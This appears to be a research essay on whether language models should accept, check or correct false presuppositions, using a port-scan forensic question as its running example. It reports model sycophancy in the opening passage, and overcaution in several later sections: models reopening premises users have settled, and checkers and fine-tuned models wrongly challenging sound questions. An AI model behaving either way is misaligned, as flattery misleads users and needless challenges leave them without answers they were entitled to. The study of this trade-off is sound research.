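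It is hard to say whether a stated belief or a presupposition influences models more. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that, when asked only to confirm what the user believed, the models often fact-checked the belief itself. A presupposition might therefore be easier to miss. But *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, as the wording went from a question to a statement to a conviction. Presuppositions also vary in strength, and *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses a five-level scale. A proper comparison would test the same false claim as a statement and as a presupposition of similar strength.

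### Assumptions the asker does not notice

The most practical objection is that people reword a question only if they notice the assumption in it. An analyst who is sure there was a scan will see nothing wrong with "the port scan activity", so the questions that most need rewording may be left unchanged.

Advice to "ask neutral questions" probably wouldn't prevent bias if it depended on each analyst's self-awareness. In Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, Sunde says that when she asks her students whether bias might influence their own decisions, a high proportion reply that they don't think it is a problem. Many examiners in her experiment said they had considered competing hypotheses to stay objective, but most had done so only in their heads, and the results still indicated bias.

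A rule about wording depends less on the analyst's doubt. For example, a team could require that any question containing "the" and the name of an event begin by asking whether the event happened. An analyst can follow this rule without doubting the event. The team can also write its standard questions in advance, when nobody is handling an alert or defending a theory. Jajodia and colleagues had a similar advantage when they rewrote the SIABENCH questions, because other people had written the originals.

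The rule would still miss assumptions that no particular word triggers, such as the assumption that the packet capture contains enough to identify the scanner. It would also make analysts reword questions about events that everyone has already confirmed, and analysts tend to abandon rules that waste their time. A program could reword the questions for them, but it would have to work out which assumptions remain unverified, so the remedy would no longer depend on the asker.

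### Questions that still name the event

"Is there any evidence of port scanning?" introduces the idea of a scan, even though it does not presuppose one. When Loftus and Zanni asked students "Did you see a...?" about things they could not have seen, the students said "yes" 7% of the time.

Models can lean towards "yes" too. In the political experiment, GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". Mistral's figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. Llama 3 showed almost no difference. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* mentions work by Braun in which models that had to agree or disagree leaned towards "no". So the lean depends on the model and the wording, and an asker cannot correct for it without knowing its direction.

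Some users have noticed the problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who prefers asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas to asking "Is Banana an allergen?" because, the user says, the model then can't predict the answer they want. This is one person's impression, not a test of the method. For the port scan, someone following this advice would write something like "Describe the traffic in this capture." A model might then describe the web attacks at length and never mention the scan, which took up far fewer packets.

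A better option is to ask for a measurement that would show whether a port scan happened, such as "For each source address, how many different ports did it try to open a connection to?" This question doesn't mention an attack. If there had been no scan, the counts would be low, and the question would not lead the model to invent a culprit.

To ask for numbers that would reveal a scan, without naming the scan, the asker has to know what one looks like and then interpret the results. That is reasonable for port scans, which analysts know well. It is harder for events such as data theft, which can leave many kinds of trace, so the asker may have to name the event and accept some risk that the model will assume it happened.

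### Keeping useful detail

Rewording can also remove information that the answerer needs. When a reworded question left out the word "PHP", Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer had the right search term. Sunde compares starting on an evidence file with too little context to walking into a library. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent argument in forensic science that context makes examiners more accurate, which would be a reason to keep it.

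Forensic scientists have a test for deciding which context to keep. Bill Thompson's *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes it, using a distinction from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let H be the hypothesis under investigation, A the alternative and E the evidence. Context is relevant to the examiner's task if it changes *p(E|H)* or *p(E|A)*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis or the alternative is true. Context that changes only how likely H seemed before the evidence was considered is irrelevant.

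Suppose H is that a port scan took place. A backup job that opens hundreds of connections every night is relevant, because it makes some scan-like traffic more probable even without a scan. A manager's certainty that there was a scan is irrelevant, because it doesn't affect what the packets would look like. By the same test, "PHP" was worth keeping, because it changes what traces a visit would leave.

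Context can be worth leaving out of a question even when it is true and important. For example, a tip that someone planned to scan the network makes a scan more likely. But the analyst can take the tip into account after the model answers, and may count it twice if the model has already used it.

Suppose, for example, that the odds of a scan on an ordinary night are 1 to 100. A tip from a reliable source makes them 25 times higher, or 1 to 4. The traffic is ten times as probable with a scan as without one, which brings the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If the model has read the tip, it may report the combined weight of tip and traffic, a factor of 250, as if it came from the traffic alone. The analyst, who also knows about the tip, then multiplies by 25 again and gets odds of 62.5 to 1, a probability of more than 98% instead of 71%.

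The analyst could avoid this by asking, "Between 02:00 and 02:30, did any machine try to connect to many different ports on the web server? If so, which machines, and how many ports did each one try?" This wording keeps the time, the target and the pattern to look for. It leaves out the tip and doesn't assume that a scan happened or that a particular number of machines took part.

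## The view that models should check assumptions first

Rewording works only if the asker notices the assumption, and people usually ask questions because they don't know something. An analyst with an alert can suspect a scan, but confirming it requires the packet capture, which the model has. Supporters of the second view therefore want the model to check whether the assumed event happened, however the question is phrased.

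Supporters of this view can also cite Kaplan (1978), who argued in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* that a respondent who leaves a false assumption uncorrected implicitly confirms it. If an analyst asks which address ran a scan and the model names one, its answer also implies that a scan took place, and both claims may end up in the incident report.

### A database that corrected its users

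Kaplan's program, CO-OP, answered questions typed in English about the contents of a database. To show why it was needed, he imagined a conversation with an ordinary system of the time. The user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977 and receives an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course and how many people passed it, and the system answers "no" and "zero". The user learns that nobody taught CIS500 that spring only after asking whether anyone did. All four answers are true, but the first three are misleading. Kaplan called this "stonewalling".

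"How many people passed CIS500?" has a true direct answer, "zero", even if there was no such course, so the course's existence is not a presupposition in the strict sense. Kaplan introduced a broader term for such cases, saying that a question *presumes* something if all of its direct answers, or all but one, imply it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took the exams, because "no" is the only direct answer that does not imply this. Anyone who knew that Sandy had not taken them would already know the answer and have no reason to ask.

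CO-OP turned each question into a set of linked groups. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" the groups are students, Fs, courses and Linguistics, linked in a chain in that order. The program first searched for students who matched the whole chain and, if it found any, listed them. If it found none, it searched for each of the nine smaller connected parts of the chain (four single groups, three pairs and two runs of three).

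Suppose the database has no linguistics courses. The search for linguistics courses finds nothing, and neither does the larger search for Fs in those courses. CO-OP reported the smallest part of the query that failed, so it replied, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." A bare "none" might have led the user to conclude that every linguistics student passed.

The program needed no special knowledge of universities to do this. It took the parts from the grammar of the question and checked them with ordinary searches, but only when the first search came back empty. Kaplan counted this as an advantage because successful questions took no extra time, but it would be a serious weakness for the port scan question. A search for the address with the most traffic always finds one, so a program built this way would never check for a scan. CO-OP also relied on the database having a record for each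 course. A packet capture has no records labelled "port scan", so someone has to define a scan before a program can search for one.

CO-OP did not correct one kind of false assumption, that there is only one of something. In a demonstration, a user asked for "the contact" at NASA headquarters, which had a different contact for each project, and the program listed them all. This seems sensible, because the user can see from the list that there is more than one.

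### Extract, check and answer

*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking a question's presuppositions whether or not a search finds an answer. Google had answered the title question with "Thomas Edison", who was not a linguist. The proposed method extracts the presuppositions, checks each one against a source and, if one fails, explains which.

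For the first step, the researchers wrote rules that use trigger words to derive presuppositions from a question. The rules turn "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" into "Some linguist invented the lightbulb". A phrase with "the" yields two presuppositions, that the thing exists and that it is unique. One of the researchers checked 162 of the resulting presuppositions and judged 83% valid. One mistake was to infer from "bachelor's degree" that a bachelor has a degree.

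For the second step, they compared each presupposition with a Wikipedia article, using models trained to judge whether one text supports another. The best version correctly labelled 79% of presuppositions as verifiable or not, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. It did clearly better than that baseline on a measure that gives both labels equal weight.

In the third step, the system replies that the question is unanswerable because "we could not verify that" some linguist invented the lightbulb. Kim and colleagues chose this wording over "it is false that" because a single article cannot rule out evidence elsewhere. Five raters compared replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions and preferred explanations of this kind to a plain statement that the question was unanswerable. The team had written those explanations by hand, so the result does not show that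 the system could produce them.

Checking presuppositions is still the weak step. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave newer models correctly extracted presuppositions and asked whether each was true. On a set built from an online database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On presuppositions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. The models tended to reject as false whatever they could not verify, which also made their answers to ordinary questions worse.

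### Checking the port scan question

For the port scan question, Kim and colleagues' rules produce the presuppositions that a scan took place and that exactly one address was responsible. The rules do not produce the assumption that the capture identifies that address, so whoever designs the check has to add it.

To find out whether there was a scan, the model can list every attempt to open a TCP connection:

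```
tshark -r capture.pcap -Y "tcp.flags.syn==1 && tcp.flags.ack==0" \
  -T fields -e ip.src -e ip.dst -e tcp.dstport | sort -u
```

The last command removes duplicates, so each combination of source, target and port appears once. Adding `| cut -f1,2 | sort | uniq -c | sort -nr` then counts how many ports each source tried on each target. In the Blue Team Labs capture, this should give about a thousand for 10.251.96.4 and its victim. The attacker's web requests, all to port 80, would add at most one. If the highest count were two or three, the model should look for a horizontal scan by counting how many machines each source tried on the same port (`cut -f1,3` in place of `cut -f1,2`). If that found nothing either, it should reply that it could not verify a TCP port scan in this capture.

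The next assumption is that one address was responsible. Several sources with high counts would disprove it, but a scan split among many machines can be harder to detect. If forty machines each try 25 of a thousand ports, no single source has a very high count, so the model should also count the distinct ports that all sources together tried on each target. If that total is high, the model can list the contributing sources, as CO-OP listed the contacts.

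Finally, the model has to check that the address is genuine. An attacker who forges a source address does not normally receive the target's replies, so cannot complete a TCP connection. The filter `ip.src==10.251.96.4 && tcp.len>0` shows whether the suspected scanner ever sent data over a connection. In this capture it did, when it attacked the website. That is good evidence that the address was real, but more than one machine may have been using it. If the address belonged to a router with many machines behind it, the model should request the router's logs.

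GPT-4o-mini could have run all of these checks. They are easier than deciding whether a claim about cancer is true, because they mostly involve counting packets in a file the model already has.

### The know-act gap

Some researchers think models can usually recognise a flawed question but fail to do so when answering. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, using FaultyScience, a collection of more than 15,000 flawed science questions.

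About 100 undergraduate and graduate students contributed questions containing natural mistakes, such as contradictory conditions or missing information. The team removed questions that were not scientific or had an obvious fault. Two annotators then independently judged whether each remaining question was unsolvable as written. They agreed that 2,610 were, and disagreed about another 13,198, which the team kept mainly for training. The test set has 1,000 questions that both annotators judged unsolvable, 125 from each of eight disciplines.

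In one example, the user gives a classifier's accuracy (95%), precision (90%) and recall (85%) on balanced data and asks for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The three figures cannot all be right. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a recall of 85% means the classifier finds 85 of the positives, and a precision of 90% means it also wrongly flags about nine negatives. It is right about 176 times out of 200, so its accuracy would be about 88%, not 95%. GPT-4 calculated an F1 score of 0.874 without comment. When asked whether the question was problematic, it identified the inconsistency.

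Ahn and colleagues gave four models each test question with three different prompts. The ordinary prompt asked only for an answer. The second added a hint to state any issues that made the question impossible to answer. The direct prompt asked the model to say, yes or no, whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, and to explain why. The table shows how often each model recognised the fault.

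| Model | Ordinary prompt | With hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

Ahn and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns the know-act gap. They attribute it to models generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is one of several rival explanations. The gap is encouraging for people who hold the second view, because models seem to be able to find faults already and only need to be made to use that ability.

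The low scores partly reflect a strict standard. When the team later compared these models with one they had trained, they counted a reply as a success only if it recognised the fault and gave no substantive answer based on corrected premises. A model that noted the inconsistent accuracy figure and then calculated F1 could therefore fail, even though F1 doesn't depend on accuracy and many users would want that reply.

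The faults in FaultyScience also differ from the fault in a question that asks about a port scan when the capture contains none. The team classed only 12% of the questions as containing incorrect information. The rest are inconsistent, nonsensical or incomplete, and a careful reader can often see this from the question alone.

### Training a model to decide first

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, DeIllusionLLM, is a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained to first decide whether to diagnose a question or answer it. It begins each reply with a marker for the chosen mode, then writes either a verdict on the question or an ordinary answer.

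The team gave a teacher model each training question twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the direct one. They placed the answer marker before the first reply and the diagnosis marker before the second, and trained the new model on both. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B itself in one version and a GPT-4 model in another.

Ordinary training averages the error over all the tokens in a reply. In a reply of 300 tokens, the marker would count for only a three-hundredth of the total. The team therefore calculated the error for a reply as

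error on the marker + average error on the remaining tokens,

which makes the marker count as much as everything after it. They also gave ordinary answers a weight of 0.6 and diagnoses a weight of 1, to encourage the model to diagnose.

The version that learned from Qwen's own replies recognised the fault in 67.8% of test questions under the ordinary prompt, up from 10.8%. The version that learned from GPT-4 reached 42.7%. Training on Qwen's replies only slightly reduced accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions, with two fewer correct answers out of 187 on causation and one fewer out of 448 on difficult science.

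Those scores don't reflect how the model handled sound questions. The version taught by GPT-4 began with the diagnosis marker on 54% of the FaultyScience questions, but also on 32% of the causation questions and 20% of the science questions, where there was nothing to diagnose. It usually went on to answer, but 13% of its replies to the causation questions were diagnoses instead of answers. Some of these may have correctly found the question valid, but they still left the user without an answer.

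The training data may explain this. All the training questions came from FaultyScience, and each appeared with both markers, so the data included no sound questions paired only with answers. A model that had learned only the weights would give the diagnosis marker a probability of 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, on every question. Adding sound questions to the training data would be an obvious improvement.

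Prompting a model to decide first takes fewer resources than training it to do so, but it can make its responses less accurate. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) prompted a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

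### Did the models know all along?

Every question in the FaultyScience test set is faulty, so a model that always answered "yes" when asked about a fault would score 100% on the direct prompt without being able to tell faulty questions from sound ones. To interpret Qwen's 95%, we need to know how often it would answer "yes" about a sound question. A "yes" would multiply the odds that a question is faulty by 19 if that rate were 5%, but by only 1.25 if it were 76%.

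Two other experiments included sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, took 120 questions with a false presupposition and 120 without from a Reddit forum, and told two small models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 13 models sound and flawed versions of the same mechanics problems. Their warning told the models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and let them report a problem as "flawed". The table combines the results for 12 of the models and shows gpt-oss-120b separately.

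| Experiment | Flawed questions challenged: no warning | Flawed: warning | Sound questions challenged: no warning | Sound: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner: Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 74% | 0% | 57% |
| Wagner: Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 76% | 0% | 78% |
| Yang and Wang: 12 models | 57% | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Yang and Wang: gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 75% | 0% | 40% |

Wagner's results are what we would expect if asking models to look for faults mostly makes them report faults, whether or not they exist. Qwen2.5-7B challenged sound questions slightly more often than flawed ones. One false correction was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Testing these models only on flawed questions would have suggested that they could identify about three-quarters of the faults.

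The wording of the request also matters. When Wagner asked models to rate whether a question's premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B leaned the other way and rated both kinds highly, averaging 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84 for those with flawed ones.

In Yang and Wang's experiment, by contrast, the warning greatly increased the number of flaws that 12 of the models caught and produced only four false alarms in 240 sound problems, so these models could clearly tell flawed problems from sound ones. Most were larger and newer than Wagner's, and they could find the flaws by doing the calculation, whereas Wagner's models had to know the relevant facts. It is hard to say which difference matters more. As with the mechanics problems, a model can settle the port scan question by calculation, in this case by counting packets. FaultyScience has no comparable control, so Qwen's 95% could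 reflect an ability to detect flaws, a readiness to say "yes", or some of each.

A model that can tell flawed questions from sound ones when asked may not have noticed the flaw beforehand, since the request may have prompted a check it would otherwise have skipped. What the model writes while answering is better evidence that it noticed. In one of Yang and Wang's harder problems, the loads on a beam must lift its left end, but a gauge reading shows that the end moved down. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and marked it "solved". Fable 5.1 and two other recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems in this set, and they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, used the gauge reading in its calculation. It missed 28 of its 30 flawed problems, and in 21 of those replies it neither checked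 nor mentioned the flaw. The term "know-act gap" fits failures where the model stated the flaw, but it is a poor description of those where the model gave no sign of noticing it.

The first kind is common in other subjects. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B detected the flaw in 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases it detected the flaw and then ignored it in its final answer. A model made to check an assumption may still need an instruction about what to do if the assumption is false.

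Researchers have also looked for knowledge that models do not state. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a question is flawed. Wagner compared probes with asking the models directly about the premises. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a random flawed question as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the Reddit questions, probes scored between 0.69 and 0.78, and direct questions scored between 0.43 and 0.67. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) compared a probe with models' written verdicts on unsolvable mathematics problems. For Gemma 4 31B in English, the two agreed on 27% of problems under a standard prompt and on 76% when the prompt allowed the model to say that a problem was unsolvable.

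This suggests that models have some information about flaws that they do not use. It does not show that the models recognized the flaws, because the researchers trained the probes on the correct labels, and a probe can learn to extract a pattern that the model itself never uses to identify flaws.

The information can still be useful. Wagner used a probe to decide which questions should include an instruction to challenge false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B then challenged 42% of flawed questions and 14% of sound ones. It caught fewer flaws than when every question included the instruction, but raised far fewer false alarms.

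In the port scan example, GPT-4o-mini could get the missing information only by running a suitable command on the capture. DeIllusionLLM's method would not help much here, because the model's first token, which it generates before processing any packets, determines whether it diagnoses the question or answers it. An agent with tools would have to choose between the two after counting the ports.

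## The view that most assumptions should be accepted

On a third view, a model should normally accept a question's assumptions and answer it. People could not hold a conversation if they checked everything others assumed, and most of what people assume is true. A model that keeps asking for proof spends much of its effort on problems that do not exist, and sometimes "corrects" users who were right.

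The argument is somewhat persuasive even for port scans. An analyst who asks which IP address was responsible also assumes that the capture comes from the right network and that nobody has altered the file. Checking whether a scan happened relies on the same assumptions, since a count of SYN packets is reliable only if the file is. A model that had to verify every assumption could never finish the check, so the dispute is about which assumptions it should accept.

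### How accommodation works

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared conversation to baseball. A conversation has a kind of score, which includes whatever the parties currently presuppose, and what a speaker can acceptably say depends on it. Unlike a baseball score, this score tends to adjust to make what the speaker says acceptable. A batter may walk to first base after four pitches that count as "balls". If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. But if someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" when nobody has mentioned any children, the listeners will usually start to take it for granted that Fred has some, so it would be odd to add "and Fred has children".

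Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. If a remark requires the presupposition P, and the parties did not already presuppose P, they begin to as soon as someone makes the remark. The rule holds only within limits, one of which is that nobody objects.

The rule describes what people presuppose, and those presuppositions may be false. An analyst who asks for the IP responsible for the port scan activity can make a scan part of what the participants take for granted, but the question doesn't change which packets are in the capture.

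Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explained why accommodation is often reasonable. In one example, Alice tells Bob she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know she had a sister, but he can tell from her words that she expects them both to take this for granted, and he believes her because people know whether they have sisters. If he understood the assumption but did not believe it, it would not become a shared belief.

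A model can identify the analyst's assumption from the port scan question. Whether it should accept that assumption depends on the analyst's evidence for it. An analyst who has read the traffic is in Alice's position, but one who has seen only an alert is not.

A presupposition can also be the wrong way to convey something true. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel. A daughter whose father doesn't know she is engaged tells him she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father has no reason to doubt the engagement, but he will probably want to talk about it, so she should have told him directly. People will also want to discuss an attack on the network, which is a reason to report it in its own sentence even when it is certain.

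A listener sometimes accepts an assumption he knows is false. For example, Alice might mention "the man drinking a martini" when Bob knows the man's glass contains Perrier. Bob may not correct her, because he can tell which man she means and the drink doesn't matter. He is more likely to correct her if she looks at his baby daughter and asks "How old is he?", and he can do so by answering "She is ten months old."

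For this reason, Stalnaker defined common ground by what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it. Accepting something without believing it causes no trouble at a party, but in an investigation someone may copy the model's answer into a report, where readers will take the scan as a finding. Whether there was a scan also matters far more to the analyst than the man's drink matters to Alice. If there was no scan, a model can correct the analyst as briefly as Bob corrected Alice: "The backup server made those connections."

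### Premises the user has already settled

Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) ask in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* what it means for AI agents to follow human norms for handling common ground. Larson complains in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models* that models often break these norms by reopening premises the user has already settled.

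Larson distinguishes between asking whether to accept a premise and assuming it to see what follows. When a physician reports that a biopsy confirmed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, people move on to treatment and prognosis. They don't ask whether there was a biopsy unless they have reason to doubt it. In Larson's experience, models keep asking whether there was really a diagnosis. Larson blames training that rewards caution. A model wastes a security analyst's time in the same way if it asks whether there was a port scan after a colleague has confirmed it.

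The essay includes no measurements. A reader's comment below it describes a related problem, in which a model rejects a premise because its training data is out of date, then often accepts it when the user supplies newer evidence. In such cases the user has more current information than the model, and checking the question against the model's training data makes the answer worse.

The biopsy example is also easy because the physician states the premise and gives the evidence for it, while the person asking the port scan question does neither.

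### How often assumptions are false

The case for accepting every assumption is stronger when false assumptions are rarer. Estimates of how many real questions contain one range from under 5% to about a quarter, depending on who is asking and what the researchers count.

Wang and colleagues drew questions at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and labelled 100 of them. About 13% contained a false presupposition, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21% by chance alone. Second annotators agreed with 85% of the labels, so more questions were disputed than were labelled as having a false presupposition. The team also discarded questions it could not judge, such as those that needed specialist knowledge, and people may well make more false assumptions about specialist subjects.

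Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false presuppositions at a higher rate, in 26% of 8,466 questions (25% in the test set) from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They counted a presupposition as false if the most upvoted reply identified it as false. People go to this forum when something puzzles them, often because they have misunderstood it. One user wrongly assumed that power plants store current and asked how they do it. Another team found a rate of 10% on the same forum because it did not count replies that rejected only part of an assumption.

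Few of these mistakes are like assuming that a port scan happened when it didn't. Yu and colleagues classed only three of a random sample of 50 false presuppositions (6%) as wrongly assuming that something exists. Most of the others involved a mistaken property, action or cause. If that proportion held for the whole set, fewer than 2% of the questions would wrongly assume that something exists, though three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

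The figure of 21% from Kim and colleagues applies only to unanswerable questions. They examined 100 unanswerable questions with words such as "who" and "what" from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. In 30% of them, they found a presupposition that they could not verify in the accompanying Wikipedia article. Questions with such words make up about 69% of the set, so they estimated that unverifiable presuppositions account for about 21% of its unanswerable questions. Roughly half the questions in the set are unanswerable, so the share of all questions is about 11%.

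An assumption may be true even if one article doesn't confirm it. Yu and colleagues counted only false presuppositions and found them in fewer than 5% of Natural Questions entries, probably because the dataset's creators had filtered the questions aggressively. Wang and colleagues quote the 21% beside their own 13%, but the two figures measure different things.

Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, collected 4,012 questions about the 200 most prescribed medications in the United States. The questions came from Google's "People Also Ask" feature, which suggests related questions to people who search. GPT-5 labelled 646 of them (16.1%) as having an incorrect presupposition. One was "Why is metformin banned in the US?", although metformin is a very common drug. It labelled another 7.5% as dangerous, including one about whether humans can take a dog's trazodone. The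 rate among questions that patients type themselves could be higher or lower, because Google chose which questions to suggest and each one counts once, however many people ask it.

Some datasets can't be used to estimate how often questions contain false assumptions, because all of their questions do by design. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write patients' questions based on 994 myths about cancer, and kept those whose false assumption a model had failed to correct. Physicians reviewed 888 of these and approved 585.

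None of these samples consists of security questions. Security analysts often ask about alerts, many of which are false alarms, so false presuppositions may be much more common in their questions than in ordinary ones.

### Catching false assumptions and rejecting true ones

The best evidence for the third view comes from the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, published in August 2026. They tested whether methods for catching false presuppositions also worsen answers to sound questions. They used four benchmarks: search-engine queries, the Reddit questions from CREPE, a version of Cancer-Myth that includes sound questions, and Syn-QA², which pairs true and false questions built from a database of facts. One of the false questions in Syn-QA² is about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

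The team tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models with several methods:

- asking the question directly;
- telling the model to look for errors before answering;
- having the model decide whether the question contains a false assumption, then either explain the mistake or answer;
- extracting the presuppositions, checking them and answering accordingly, in three versions;
- automatically tuning the prompt, either on false-presupposition questions alone or on both kinds.

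They also fine-tuned one model and tried switching off parts of models that earlier work had linked to accepting false premises. For methods that could use outside evidence, they varied the amount from none to every passage they had collected. They gave Gemini web search as well.

Gemini graded all the models' answers, including its own, from 1 to 5. When a question contained a false presupposition, an answer got 1 for ignoring or reinforcing it and 5 for clearly correcting it. Answers to sound questions got 1 for wrongly claiming a false assumption and 5 for answering normally. On a sample from the other three benchmarks, Gemini's grades matched those of three graduate students at least as well as the students' grades matched one another. The team did not run this test on the cancer answers, which require medical expertise.

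In almost every setting, methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on true ones. When Gemini answered the cancer questions directly, without added evidence, it answered every sound question normally, but 69% of its answers to false-presupposition questions got the lowest grade. When it first had to decide whether a question contained a false assumption, it fully corrected 92% of the false presuppositions but wrongly challenged 94% of the sound questions. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B challenged every sound cancer question. Its training data had paired false presuppositions about cancer with sound questions from a general science set, so it may have learned to reject questions about cancer.

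Gemini's direct answers to the cancer questions show no sign of the habit Larson describes, although these were single questions, not long conversations. Small models did show it on Syn-QA², where Olmo 3 7B wrongly challenged 53% of the sound questions when answering directly. Even when answering directly, Gemini fully corrected 76% of the false presuppositions on Syn-QA² with no instruction to look for them, and 89% when it could search the web.

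Wang and colleagues trace the trade-off to the fact-checking step. When Gemini checked the cancer presuppositions one at a time, it classified 93 to 98% of the false ones correctly but only 13 to 33% of the true ones, depending on how much evidence it had and whether it reasoned first. Reasoning first made it accept fewer true presuppositions, however much evidence it had. These scores are not far from the 100% and 0% that a checker would get by rejecting every presupposition.

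These errors add up when a question has several presuppositions, because rejecting one is enough to trigger a correction. Gemini's best rate for accepting true presuppositions was 76%, on Syn-QA². At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would accept all three of the port scan question's assumptions only 44% of the time.

The cancer result may exaggerate how badly Gemini checks facts. In one of the sound questions, a man says that his pregnant wife has breast cancer and that her oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy. The annotators extracted the presupposition that terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. The checking prompt supplied this presupposition without the rest of the question. It is doubtful as a general statement, so a checker would have some reason to reject it. Anyone who extracts assumptions from a security question could make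 the same mistake by leaving out the evidence the question gives for them.

### The break-even point

To estimate how a method would perform on an ordinary mix of questions, Wang and colleagues combined its two scores:

E = pF + (1 − p)T

Here p is the share of questions with a false presupposition, F is the average score on those questions, and T is the average score on the rest. They set p to 0.13, their estimate from WildChat.

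Suppose that direct answering scores F = 2 and T = 4.8, while a checker scores F = 4.5 and T = 3.5. With p = 0.13, direct answering gets 0.13 × 2 + 0.87 × 4.8 = 4.44, and the checker gets 0.13 × 4.5 + 0.87 × 3.5 = 3.63. The checker gains 2.5 points on each false-presupposition question and loses 1.3 on each sound one, so the two methods break even when

2.5p = 1.3(1 − p), which gives p = 1.3/3.8, or about 34%.

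Checking is better only if more than about a third of the questions contain a false presupposition, and all the estimates above for ordinary questions are lower.

The real results include a case much like this one. The table gives Gemini's average scores on the cancer questions without added evidence, calculated from the percentage of answers at each grade.

| Method | F | T | E at p = 13% | Beats direct answering when p exceeds |
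|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | – |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% |
| Extract and check (the PreWoMe version) | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% |
| Decide first whether an assumption is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering is the best method by this measure. For Gemini on cancer questions, however, the tuned prompt does just as well: it is very slightly ahead without added evidence, and the two are level when averaged over all four amounts of evidence. The prompt was tuned on examples from the same benchmark, so it might do worse elsewhere. Still, it caught more false presuppositions with almost no loss on the sound questions, so the trade-off is smaller for some methods than for others.

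A model also need not treat p as fixed. In the medication data, 23% of the questions that followed one with an incorrect presupposition also contained an incorrect presupposition, compared with 15% of those that followed any other question. The researchers' program clicked through Google's suggestions at random, so the difference reflects how Google links questions, not how patients think. But it illustrates how the history of a conversation can make a false assumption more or less likely, and a model could check more readily when one is more likely.

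### What a better checker would change

Supporters of checking can reply that the problem in these results is weak checkers rather than checking itself. Wang and colleagues largely agree, and call for methods that catch false presuppositions without making other answers worse.

The break-even point depends heavily on the checker's accuracy. If the checker in the constructed case scored T = 4.7 instead of 3.5, it would lose only 0.1 points on each sound question, and checking would be the better policy whenever p exceeded 0.1/2.6, or about 4%. Such a score may be realistic where a model can test the assumption by calculation, as with Yang and Wang's mechanics problems or the port scan question.

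A model can also check an assumption without annoying anyone. The grading for sound questions penalises only doubts that appear in the answer, so a model that counts the ports, finds the scan and then names the address would still get a 5.

This reply is convincing for the port scan, but it doesn't cover every assumption in a question. Many assumptions take a lot of work to check, and others are impossible for the model to check, like a patient's account of what the doctor recommended. Even a quick check adds work if the model repeats it for every later question about the same scan.

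### When errors differ in cost

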